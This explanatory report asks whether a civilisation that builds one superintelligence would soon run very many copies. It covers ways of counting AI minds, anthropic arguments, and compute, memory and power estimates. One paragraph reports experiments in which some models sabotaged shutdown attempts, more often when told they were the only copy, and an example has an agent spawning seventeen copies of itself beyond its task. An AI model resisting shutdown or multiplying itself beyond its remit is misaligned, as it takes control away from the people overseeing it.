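# Would a civilisation that can build superintelligence quickly build very many, and what energy and computing power would that take?

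## The claim and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether anyone will and what would happen if they did. Many of those arguments depend on the claim that if a civilisation can build one superintelligence, it will soon have very many, though this claim often gets no more than a sentence.

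Pereira (2017) states the claim most clearly, as the first premise of *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*: "If we create a single example of AI++, then many will be created." (AI++ means superintelligence, defined below.) He uses it to argue that superintelligence will probably never exist, because if it did, machine minds would vastly outnumber human ones. Other writers rely on large numbers of machine minds for different purposes. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask what moral claims mass-produced digital minds would have on everyone else's resources. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that AI research could speed up dramatically, partly because one company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers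 once the software is good enough.

Pereira calls his premise fairly plausible but gives no calculation for it. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argues that because an AI is software, once the first one exists another copy costs almost nothing, "hardware aside", and artificial minds could quickly become very numerous. That exception matters because a copy can't run without chips, and chips need factories and electricity.

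### Two definitions of superintelligence

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gives the usual definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, social skill and wisdom. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. A chess computer doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because its ability is too narrow. Companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but Bostrom excludes them because they are not intellects. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. This exclusion matters later in the report because a million cooperating copies of an AI would look rather like a company.

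Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets a higher bar. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. This needs a single scale on which mice, people and machines all have a place, and Chalmers admits that he assumes one for simplicity. Two of his stipulations help with counting. Speed alone does not count as intelligence, so running a human-level system a thousand times faster does not make it an AI++. And he measures intelligence by behaviour, which lets one ask how many superintelligences there would be without first settling whether any of them feels anything. (Pereira cannot set consciousness aside like this, since his argument is about conscious minds.)

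In this report, superintelligence means Bostrom's version, a system that beats the best human in every field, unless an argument specifically needs AI++. An AI++ system, which would be as far beyond Einstein as Einstein was beyond a mouse, might need far more hardware per copy, but nobody knows how much more.

### Training, running and copying

A developer makes a modern AI model by training it. Computers feed enormous amounts of text and other data through a network and adjust the numbers inside it, a little at a time, until the outputs improve. A training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. The final numbers are the model's weights, and whoever has the weights can run the model. A trillion weights at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A fast office connection of ten gigabits per second could send it across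 the world in under fifteen minutes.

Running the model, known technically as inference, means using the finished weights to produce answers or do work. Here, a copy means one running process of a trained model, working on its own task, not a copy of the file. One set of weights loaded into a group of chips can serve many tasks at once, so a data centre may hold a few dozen sets of weights and run many more copies.

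Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about three quarters of an English word long, so a million tokens is around 750,000 words, more than *War and Peace*. OpenAI charges $40 for a million tokens of output from GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Tokens can also measure how much a company can run its models. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has the hardware to generate on the order of 10^13 tokens per day.

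A model produces tokens by doing arithmetic. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition, and FLOP/s is the number of them a machine does each second. The H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, does about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in AI work. A person doing one sum per second would need about 32 million years to do as many operations as the chip does in one second. Newer chips are faster, so analysts count chips in H100-equivalents. A chip with three times the processing performance of an H100 counts as three.

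Training compute is measured as a total, in FLOP, and running compute as a rate, in FLOP/s. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, would take a hundred thousand H100s about twelve days at full speed. In practice it would take several times longer, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The developer only has to do this computation once, but each running copy occupies part of the hardware for as long as it runs.

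Electricity has the same distinction between rate and total. Power is the rate, measured in watts. Energy is the total, measured in watt-hours, and equals power multiplied by time. A two-kilowatt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 100 watt-hours. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a day of continuous work uses nearly 17 kilowatt-hours, somewhat more than half of what an average American household uses in a day. A million of them would draw 700 megawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor, excluding cooling and other equipment. The available power limits how many copies can run at once, while the total energy used determines the electricity bill.

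### Four premises

The claim bundles together four things that could each be false:

- (A) Running another copy costs far less than building the first system.
- (B) The chips and energy for very many copies exist or soon will.
- (C) Someone able to run very many wants to and is not stopped.
- (D) The civilisation lasts and keeps the ability.

A and B together set the maximum number of copies that could run, which is the available hardware and power divided by what one copy uses. A favourable answer on one can therefore make up for an unfavourable answer on the other. If a second superintelligence took as many resources as the first, a million of them would take a million times as many, and the claim would depend entirely on B. If copies were easy to make but chips were scarce, few copies could run at once. In 2003, Bostrom defended A and set B aside.

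C and D determine whether a civilisation gets anywhere near the ceiling and stays there. Chalmers has a similar idea, which he calls defeaters. These are things that keep intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disinclination and active prevention, which belong under C, and disaster, which belongs under D. He also notes that a shortage of resources could count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the capacity was never there. Giving chips and energy their own premise avoids having to choose between these readings.

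Even people who use the claim concede that C might fail. Bostrom allows that efficiency might favour putting all the computing resources into a single super-intellect. Pereira allows that there could be one AI++ that keeps growing, that a small number could live alongside humans, or that most computing power could go to something else, such as simulations. Any of these could happen without a shortage of chips. But C needs only one willing actor with enough hardware, unless others intervene.

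People cite the record of scientific progress as support for B and for the word "soon", not as a separate premise. Chalmers writes that, because computer technology "always advances", it is natural to expect AI+ shortly after AI. Yet in the same paper he calls hardware trends a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive, because he thinks software is the bigger obstacle. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that Moore's law, which he stated as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months, would keep its predictive power for perhaps fifteen more years. By 2003 he was warning against using the history of other breakthroughs to predict the emergence of superintelligence. If that warning is right, past progress cannot show whether superintelligences would multiply quickly.

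### How many, and how soon

"Very many" and "quickly" are too vague to test, so each gets three values. "Very many" means a thousand, a million or a billion copies running at the same time. "Quickly" means within one year, ten years or a hundred years of when the first superintelligence begins to run.

A thousand copies is on the scale of one company's research staff, since Chan and colleagues put the number of researchers at frontier AI companies in the thousands. A billion is roughly one copy for every eight people alive. In one year, a civilisation would mostly be limited to the hardware it already has or has on order, because manufacturing new chips and building data centres takes years. Ten years is enough to build chip factories and power stations, and a hundred years allows time for industries that don't exist yet.

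The combinations differ enormously in difficulty. If the count starts at one copy and grows steadily, this is how often it has to double:

| Time allowed | To reach a thousand | To reach a million | To reach a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | every 37 days | every 18 days | every 12 days |
| Ten years | every year | every 6 months | every 4 months |
| A hundred years | every 10 years | every 5 years | every 3 years and 4 months |

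The count could start above one, because the hardware that trained the system might run many copies as soon as training ends. If the count starts at a thousand, every target moves one column to the left, so reaching a million within ten years requires a doubling every year instead of every six months.

Different arguments also need different cells of the table. Pereira's premise has no date, and because he counts minds across all of time, a century's delay barely affects his argument. Chan and colleagues worry about years of progress compressed into months, so a million copies in the hundredth year would not support theirs. Chalmers stipulates that "soon after" means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. Bostrom in 2003 goes as far as days. But both are describing the step up to superintelligence, and the quick arrival of the first system is not evidence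 that a factory can make chips for the next million.

### Where AI systems stand in late 2026

The strongest public models are impressive but very uneven. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads a widely used composite index with 65 points, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 62, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). An OpenAI researcher quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* claims that Astra beats top human intelligence "in some domains", which, even if true, is far short of practically every field. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried those two models and four others on real tasks from its own work, none met its standard for an employee. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes superintelligence as still to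 come. No system, then, is generally recognised as a superintelligence, and any figure for what one would cost to run is an extrapolation from weaker systems. The estimate by Chan and colleagues explicitly assumes that expert-level AI researchers will cost about as much to run as today's models do.

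## What counts as one superintelligence and what counts as many

Suppose a company has trained a single superintelligent model and runs it on ten thousand H100s. It has loaded the weights a hundred times, and each loaded set works on a thousand tasks at once. The tasks belong to 200 long-running projects, each with its own goals and a memory that carries over from one task to the next. A copy gets through as much work in a day as five employees. How many superintelligences does the company have? With these invented numbers, there are at least five answers:

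| Unit | What it picks out | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | A distinct set of weights | 1 |
| Lasting individual | Something with its own memory and goals | 200 |
| Running copy | A process working on its own task | 100,000 |
| Human-equivalent worker | Output that matches one person's working day | 500,000 |
| Total computation | Arithmetic per second, at full speed | 10^19 FLOP/s |

So the company is well past a thousand if one counts running copies, and short of it if one counts lasting individuals.

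Engineers already use several of these units side by side. *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on standards for AI agents, treats two deployments of the same weights as one model, even if they behave differently, but notes that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. In *Counting (on) large language models* (2026), Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt complain that philosophers have been less careful, with much of the literature assuming an answer to the question of identity without a framework for counting. They propose four levels of analysis, partly by analogy with ordinary software. The analogy is a good one, because when forty people in an office have the same word processor open, they are running a single program to update, but each of the forty processes needs its own memory.

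### Shiller's four measures of scale

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) had to choose a unit before forecasting. By digital minds he means AI systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, which make them candidates for moral consideration. He considers four ways to measure how many, or how much, of them there will be.

Counting distinct individuals matches how people count each other, but it is hard to apply to software, because software can move between machines and its owner can clone or split it. Tying each individual to a piece of hardware doesn't help much, because the same hardware may run several models. Measuring cognitive work, meaning the basic computations that all these systems perform, avoids the problem of identity, but it requires explaining what 10^19 FLOP/s amounts to and estimating how much of the time the chips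 are busy.

Welfare significance, meaning how well or badly the minds' lives can go, might not match either of those measures. If one digital mind can have far more at stake than a person, a small population might matter more than a large one. Measuring welfare also requires a theory of it, and the theories disagree. A system with strong desires and no conscious experience might count for a lot on one theory and for nothing on another. Social significance is the effect on everyone else. People form many of their beliefs by talking to each other, so a company whose systems do much of the talking could gain considerable influence. A measure based on conversation would miss a million copies that design chips and never talk to anyone, even though they could greatly affect the pace of research.

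Shiller chooses to count individuals, which he distinguishes by the role they play. If one model on one group of chips provides a hundred people with a virtual friend each, he counts a hundred individuals. He also treats "mindedness" as a matter of degree. A system gets a score from 1 to 3 on each of five traits, and its mindedness is the square of the total, divided by 225, so a system that scores 10 counts about twice as much as one that scores 7. This works for comparing a chatbot with a more agent-like assistant, but it's less useful for superintelligence because the total can't exceed 15, and a very capable assistant could already score that.

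### One model, a thousand conversations

Data centres usually process conversations in batches. The chips read the model's weights from memory once and use them to compute the next token of many conversations together. This could count as one mind, many minds or none.

In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) supposes that each conversation would produce consciousness if it ran alone, and asks how many minds there are when a cluster interweaves them. He finds two positions coherent, that many minds share the cluster and that it holds at most one, and sees no clear way to decide between them.

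Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates for what the individual would be, including two of their own. Applied to a thousand conversations with one model, the candidates give very different totals:

| The individual is ... | Count |
|---|---|
| The model | 1 |
| The physical instance: particular hardware running the model | One for each machine or group of chips |
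| The virtual instance: the model as it runs on one conversation | 1,000 |
| The thread: the conversation's memory, even if another model takes over | 1,000 |
| The instance-persona: one character within one conversation | 1,000, or more if characters change midway |
| The model-persona: one character across all conversations | One for each character |

Counting by hardware fits badly with how data centres work, because successive steps of one conversation can run in New York, Texas and California, and each machine also handles other people's conversations. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours counting by thread. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects the first four options. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little to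 sustain a lasting mind.

They reply that the model carries forward much more than the words. At each token it stores intermediate results, which later steps read through a mechanism called attention. They calculate that when Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, predicts the token after position 101, it draws on 64,000 channels from earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. The stored results do connect one step to the next, but a data centre could delete them and recompute them from the transcript and the weights. A sceptic could therefore say that the stored results are the same thin link in a more convenient form.

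The model-persona view can also give very small populations. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate it with the television series *Pantheon*, in which an engineer's captors upload his mind, run several instances of him in parallel and wipe their memories every day. The instances know nothing of each other, but it's natural to say they are all him. If so, a model trained to have one fixed character would have one mind, however many conversations it was having. Running those conversations would take the same hardware whether we counted one mind or many.

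### Copies that pause, split or work together

A language model stops between every two tokens. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that if a busy data centre causes a delay in the middle of a reply, the model is dormant until the next token, and that a user can restart a stalled conversation later. A paused copy therefore takes up storage but needs almost no computation. If the operator duplicates the saved state and resumes both versions, two copies with the same past are running, and they need twice the computing power. It is harder to say how many individuals there are, since each copy has an equal claim to be the original. "Very many" therefore has to mean many running at the same time, because otherwise a company could make a billion superintelligences just by storing copies.

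Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, start from the more practical problem of whom to punish. In their opening story, an AI agent starts seventeen copies of itself to improve somebody's home internet, the copies bring in other companies' systems, and the household ends up using a defence contractor's network. They propose counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, and illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. The law has to treat the twins as two if Betty cares nothing for Anna, because punishing Anna won't deter Betty, but as one if each is content as long as either of them succeeds. By this test, the seventeen copies might be one agent if they had a common goal, but would be seventeen if each cared only about its own success.

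There is limited evidence on whether current models care about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when warned that they were the only copy and would never run again. They think this suggests that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But the warning also made the shutdown sound final and important, so it's hard to know which part of the wording had the effect.

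A group of AIs could perhaps count as one superintelligence even if none of its members is superintelligent. For example, a thousand copies, each about as able as a good scientist, might together outperform the best humans in nearly every field. Bostrom's 1998 definition would exclude such a group for the same reason it excludes companies, but his 2014 book *Superintelligence* counts it as a collective superintelligence. Under an untested proposal by Arbel and colleagues, the group could register as a single "algorithmic corporation", owned by humans and run by AIs, which could hold property and pay damages. They expect the AIs in charge to share control only with systems that have the same goals, so each corporation would come to behave like one agent.

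### More copies, faster copies or larger ones

Bostrom's book distinguishes two other forms besides the collective one, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. (Under Chalmers's stipulation that speed is not intelligence, a speed superintelligence could fall well short of AI++.)

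The three forms correspond roughly to three ways of spending the same hardware. If the hardware does H FLOP/s, one copy at human speed needs c FLOP/s, and the copies run at s times human speed, then the number of copies N is:

N = H / (s × c)

With 10^20 FLOP/s, or a hundred thousand H100s at full speed, this gives:

| Computation one copy needs at human speed | Copies at human speed | Copies at 50 times human speed |
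|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 20 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 1 | None |

The same chips could thus run a million minds or one. A civilisation might have far more computing power than ours but very few superintelligences, because it preferred large ones. The claim that it would quickly build very many would then be false, even though it had enough chips to do so.

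The formula underestimates the computing power that fast copies need. In a large batch, many conversations share the work of reading the weights from memory. Speeding up a single copy usually means using smaller batches, so running it fifty times faster tends to take more than fifty times the computing power. Speed is also limited because a model normally has to finish one token before starting the next. Nobody knows how much the quality of larger copies would improve with a thousandfold increase in computation.

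Now compare a million copies at 50 times human speed, a scenario taken up in the next section, with 50 million copies at human speed. Both do the same amount of thinking per day and count as the same number of human-equivalent workers, as long as the work divides neatly. Often it doesn't. Take a project that would need a hundred years of one person's work, ten of which have to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before. The time it takes is

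T = 10/s + 90/(N × s) years

where the second term covers the ninety years of work that the copies can share out. Both populations get through that part in under a minute. The sequential part takes the fast copies 73 days and the slow copies ten years. A fast copy can also switch between fifty jobs and stand in for fifty slow ones, whereas fifty slow copies can't turn themselves into a fast one. If speed were free, the fast population would therefore be the better one to have. It would still need to wait for physical experiments like everyone else, and the outside world would seem very slow to it.

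### Pereira's argument from typicality

The choice of unit matters a great deal for Pereira, whose first premise is the claim that this report examines. His whole argument is short:

1. If anyone creates one AI++, many will follow.
2. If there are many, they will dominate "consciousness-space-time", meaning the total of all conscious experience, with larger and longer-lasting minds contributing more.
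3. AI++s probably do not dominate it.
4. So we will probably not create AI++.

The third premise looks strange because it makes a claim about the distant future. It comes from the Self-Sampling Assumption, which Pereira takes from Bostrom's work on observation selection effects. The assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your reference class, the group of beings you might have been for the question at hand. If 95% of people carry one variant of a gene and you don't know which variant you have, you should be 95% confident that you have the common one. Bostrom also has a version that draws from moments of experience instead of observers, so a long life counts for more than a short one.

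Pereira adds a weight for the size of the mind, and calls the result the Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption. He needs the weight because animals vastly outnumber humans, so if every conscious creature counted equally, a human would be a very unusual observer. If human minds contain much more experience than animal minds, a random draw weighted by experience might well pick a human. But superintelligent minds would be larger still, so if the future were full of them, nearly all experience would be theirs, and it would be surprising to find yourself a human. He concludes that such a future is unlikely.

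His argument covers conscious life everywhere. It includes no obstacle to building superintelligence, and is compatible with a few civilisations building it, provided most never do.

Premise 1 matters less to Pereira's conclusion than it seems. The single, ever-growing AI++ that he allows for would make the premise false as he states it, but he thinks that system would dominate consciousness-space-time just as much as many separate ones would, so the conclusion stands. The hardware trade-off applies here too. If experience grows in proportion to computation, which is a big assumption, his argument needs a large total amount of computation, whether the chips run a million minds or one.

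Pereira takes simulations more seriously as a threat. Future computers might be used to simulate worlds full of human-level minds, which would leave less computing power for AI++s and make minds like ours common again. He replies that a computer can't simulate something as complex as the universe around it in real time, and that simulations within simulations would have fewer and fewer resources. That seems right, but what matters is the share of computing power that goes to human-level minds, and a civilisation could give them most of it without simulating a whole universe. Pereira accepts that a simulation could hold more conscious beings than the reality that runs it if it simulated their surroundings in less detail, though he expects those beings to have rather impoverished lives.

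Premise 2 requires AI++s to be conscious, which is open to doubt, but premise 3 is the most open to dispute because it depends on a sampling rule that philosophers of anthropic reasoning have not agreed on. Pereira defends it with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand in a later one. If you get an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, because if everyone does so, five thousand people win and three lose. But everyone in this example knows that the five thousand will exist, whereas in the case of superintelligence we are trying to work out whether the later group will exist.

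Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the main rival rule, your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. Suppose you start out thinking that a future with AI++s is as likely as one without, and that it would contain a million times as much experience. On Pereira's rule, you are a million times less likely to find yourself human if AI++s are coming, so your confidence in them should fall from one half to about one in a million. The rival rule, weighted by experience in the same way, first multiplies the odds of the larger future by a million because it contains more experience, which cancels the reduction and leaves your confidence at one half. The rival rule is awkward too, because it would make you nearly certain that the universe is enormous before you had looked at it.

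Someone who accepts self-sampling can still dispute Pereira's reference class, which includes all conscious observers at all times. If the class contains only beings of roughly human intelligence, the number of AI++s has no bearing on whether a human is typical. The weighting by size is also open to challenge, because he introduces it to make humans come out as typical and admits that it's an open question whether they do. His argument therefore gives a reason to doubt a future dominated by superintelligence only to people who accept his sampling rule, reference class and weighting.

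### Which unit for which question

For questions about chips and electricity, the natural unit is the running copy, since each one takes up hardware whether or not it is an individual. Human-equivalent workers are a better unit for questions about research or the economy, though this count doesn't show whether the copies are fast or slow. The number of lasting individuals matters for law, morality and whether the copies would act as a group. Pereira's argument depends on total experience, and total computation is at best a rough proxy for that. The number of trained models matters mostly when something goes wrong, because every copy of a model starts with the same flaws.

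The calculations from here on count running copies or human-equivalent workers, except where the text names another unit.

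## How many copies the training hardware can run

Premise A is that running another copy costs far less than building the first system, because a developer has to train a model only once. According to Epoch AI, developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of GPUs (chips such as the H100), while a running instance needs only a few dozen, which many copies can share.

When training ends, the developer also still has the training cluster and can use it to run copies of the superintelligence. Estimating how many copies that cluster could run doesn't require a forecast of chip production.

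The premise assumes that most of the system's value is in its weights. If the first system became superintelligent only after years of learning on the job, the operator would also have to copy its accumulated notes and memories. That would require more storage but no retraining.

### From the cost of training to a number of copies

Let N be the number of weights, also called parameters, that a model uses for each token, which in many large models is only some of the total. To produce a token, the computer multiplies each of these weights by a number and adds the result to a running sum. This takes two FLOP per weight, or 2N FLOP per token.

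Training starts with the same calculation. The computer then compares the model's prediction with the real next token and works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error. Going backwards takes about twice as much arithmetic as going forwards, because the computer has to calculate two sets of corrections, one for the weights and one to pass back to the previous layer. That adds 4N, so each token of training data costs about 6N. For D tokens, the training compute C is

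C = 6 × N × D

If the run lasts T seconds, the cluster does 6ND/T FLOP/s on average. A copy that produces r tokens per second needs 2Nr FLOP/s. Dividing one by the other gives

copies = 3D / (T × r)

The number of copies the training hardware can run does not depend on the model's size. A model with ten times as many weights takes ten times as much computing power to run, but training it on the same data in the same time also takes a cluster ten times as powerful.

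Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13). Suppose a model is trained on that much data over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each copy then produces ten tokens per second. That is faster than people normally talk. The formula gives about 520,000 copies. Training the model takes as much arithmetic as running one copy continuously for about 140,000 years.

That is too generous, because chips use less of their capacity when running a model than when training one. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, assumes that a developer gets 40% of its chips' full speed in training. For running models, Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30% in an October 2025 estimate. At 40% in training and 15% in running, the number of copies falls to about 200,000.

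The number of copies would fall much more if the system had to reason at great length, or make many attempts and choose the best. If it needed 1,000 times as many tokens for the same work, each copy would have to generate 10,000 tokens per second to keep pace with an ordinary one.

| Change to the inputs | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 520,000 |
| 40% of full speed in training, 15% in running | 200,000 |
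| 1,000 times as many tokens for the same work | 500 |
| Both of these changes | 200 |
| Ten times as much training data in the same 100 days | 5,200,000 |

The last row shows that the number of copies is large because current methods need so much data to learn. A person thinking at the speed Epoch AI uses, about 240,000 tokens in a working day, would get through less than two billion tokens in twenty years. If a future system learned from that many tokens and training it still took a cluster 100 days, the model would have to be enormous, and the same cluster could run only about 60 copies. So a breakthrough that let AI learn as efficiently as people do could make the first superintelligence arrive sooner but reduce the number of copies its training hardware could run.

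How efficiently people learn depends on what counts as data. The pseudonymous devrandom, in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), counts raw sensory input, most of it visual, and finds that a person takes in more than twenty times as much data by the age of twenty as Llama 3 did in training. On that view, AI training has no great inefficiency for a breakthrough to remove.

devrandom also estimates the number of copies directly from the speed of the chips. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs, and one H100 can produce around 2,000 tokens per second with that model. At 40 tokens per second for each copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million. The formula above, with r set to 40, gives only 130,000. Most of the difference comes from T. At 40% of full speed, 24,000 H100s would need about eight days to train a model of that size, not 100, and Meta was also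 training a much larger one. A big cluster can always run a huge number of copies of a small model. For the largest model that a developer can train in a few months, which is more likely to be the first superintelligence, the lower figure is the better guide.

But a developer usually has more hardware than one training run uses. Dean guesses that OpenAI used about 40% of its computing power for training runs in 2024. If such a company used all its computing power to run the finished model, it could run two and a half times as many copies as the formula gives.

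### Memory bandwidth

Counting FLOP leaves out the time chips spend fetching data. A chip has to read a weight from memory before using it in arithmetic, and the rate at which it can read, its memory bandwidth, often limits how fast a model runs.

An H100 can read about 3.6 terabytes per second, on Dean's average for two versions of the chip, and do 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 280 FLOP for every byte it reads. But a two-byte weight requires only two FLOP per conversation, or one per byte. With only one conversation to process, the chip would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data. To use its full computing power, it has to process around 280 conversations together, so that it uses each weight 280 times per read.

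The model stores intermediate results for each conversation, and the chip has to read them again for every new token. Processing conversations together doesn't reduce this reading, because each conversation has its own results. The amount to read also grows as a conversation gets longer.

Dean works through an example with 1,000 imagined chips of 2027, each with the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and the bandwidth of 200. They run a model with ten trillion weights, which takes up five terabytes at half a byte per weight, and each conversation is 20,000 tokens long. He compares two ways of using them:

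| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing one set of weights | 1 | 10 |
| Conversations per set of weights | 440 | 10 |
| Data to read at each step | 16 terabytes | 5.3 terabytes |
| Speed of each copy | 45 tokens/s | 1,350 tokens/s |
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Total output | 20 million tokens/s | 1.35 million tokens/s |

The hardware each copy needs grows faster than its speed. Making each copy thirty times faster reduces the number of copies by a factor of 440, so the chips produce only a fifteenth as much in total.

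The estimate of 440,000 copies is optimistic because it accounts only for the chips' memory. The computation for 20 million tokens per second would require every chip to run at full speed at the lowest precision. At the utilisation that Epoch AI assumes, at most a third as many copies could run.

Long memories reduce the number of copies much further. In this example, each conversation's store takes up about 25 gigabytes. If every copy had to hold a million tokens instead of 20,000 (roughly the difference between a long report and a shelf of novels), its store would need 1.25 terabytes. Only eight would fit on each chip, so 1,000 chips could run about 8,000 copies. Developers can compress the stores, or have the model write notes and discard the rest, but a superintelligence that keeps track of a large project might need far more memory than a chatbot.

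### What other people have estimated

Holden Karnofsky made an early estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He assumed that training a system with roughly human abilities takes 10^30 FLOP and running it takes 10^14 FLOP/s. The computation used for training could then run one copy for about 300 million years or, as he put it, several hundred million copies for about a year each. The number that could run at once depends on how long the training run lasted. If it lasted 100 days, the same cluster could run more than a billion copies at the same time.

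In 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that the cluster that trained GPT-4 did 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough to run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at ten tokens per second. He expected tenfold increases with each of the next two generations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, suggested a figure of 100 million human-equivalents in *Situational Awareness* (2024), assuming that better models would not cost more per token. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, repeats a forecast he first made in 2024. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI will be able to run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, given the cluster sizes projected for about 2027.

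Three later estimates give more detail about their inputs:

| Estimate | Hardware | What one unit uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | 6% of the leading company's chips at the end of 2027, about 1 million H100-equivalents | A model with 2 trillion weights, at 500 words per second | 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models, about 480,000 H100-equivalents | 240,000 to 8 million tokens per working day | 7 million human-equivalent workers (90% interval 400,000 to 300 million) |
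| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | OpenAI's chips for running models, 10^13 tokens per day | 50,000 to 5 million tokens per researcher's working day | 2 million to 200 million researchers |

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI's chips for running models could do about 10^25 FLOP per day, after allowing for waste. GPT-5 probably used between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on usage was similar. People were sending perhaps four billion ChatGPT messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each. Other companies' software added a quarter as much again, for a total of about 20 trillion tokens. Epoch combined the two methods and got 19 trillion.

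Estimating how many tokens equal a day of human work is much harder. If a person thinks 240,000 tokens a day and each AI token is worth as much as a human one, OpenAI could deploy 80 million AI workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks from the testing organisation METR that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the number of workers to between 2.4 and 24 million. The estimate of seven million is a compromise between these approaches, which is why its interval is so wide. It covers only tasks that the AI can do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced that many employees.

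Chan and colleagues use the same method for AI research. In a benchmark of research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. From that figure, they estimate that the training hardware could run 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The weak point is the token count, because an AI that matched an expert all day might have to write far more than those models did, or might need to write less.

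So much of the disagreement between forecasters is about how many tokens a day of human work takes, rather than about hardware. Aschenbrenner assumed that people think at 100 tokens per minute, or 48,000 in an eight-hour day. The top of Epoch's range is 8 million tokens per day, which makes the population that the same hardware can run more than 150 times smaller.

Dean's estimate is the most relevant to the claim, because he alone in the table counts superintelligences, but it is also the most speculative. His summary gives a million copies at 50 times human speed, while his own table for the last quarter of 2027 has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, about 30 times human speed. Part of the gap may be that the table averages over the quarter. More importantly, he expects the best model to shrink from ten trillion weights to two trillion during 2027, while improving from the level of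 a median human researcher to far beyond any human, because he expects AI systems to make huge advances in AI software that year. If superintelligence arrived without that reduction in size, his figure of a million would be much too high.

Dean also explains why the company would use only 6% of its chips to run copies. The copies need computing power for their experiments, and he allots 35% to that. Past some point, adding copies would just leave each one with fewer machines to work with.

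### Dividing by the brain

An older way to make these estimates is to compare computers with brains. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Epoch's 10^25 FLOP per day is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so OpenAI's chips would be enough for

1.2 × 10^20 / 10^15 ≈ 116,000 brains

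Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. Its rounded figures don't give that ratio, since seven million divided by 116,000 is about 60.

Even a factor of 60 exaggerates the disagreement, because one method counts brains running around the clock and the other counts workers doing eight-hour days. A brain-sized program that never slept would do three such days of work every 24 hours, so the 116,000 brains equal about 350,000 human workers. Seven million is 20 times that. The remaining gap is real, because on Epoch's figures GPT-5 needs only a twentieth of the arithmetic a brain would use in eight hours to do a day's work on the tasks it can do.

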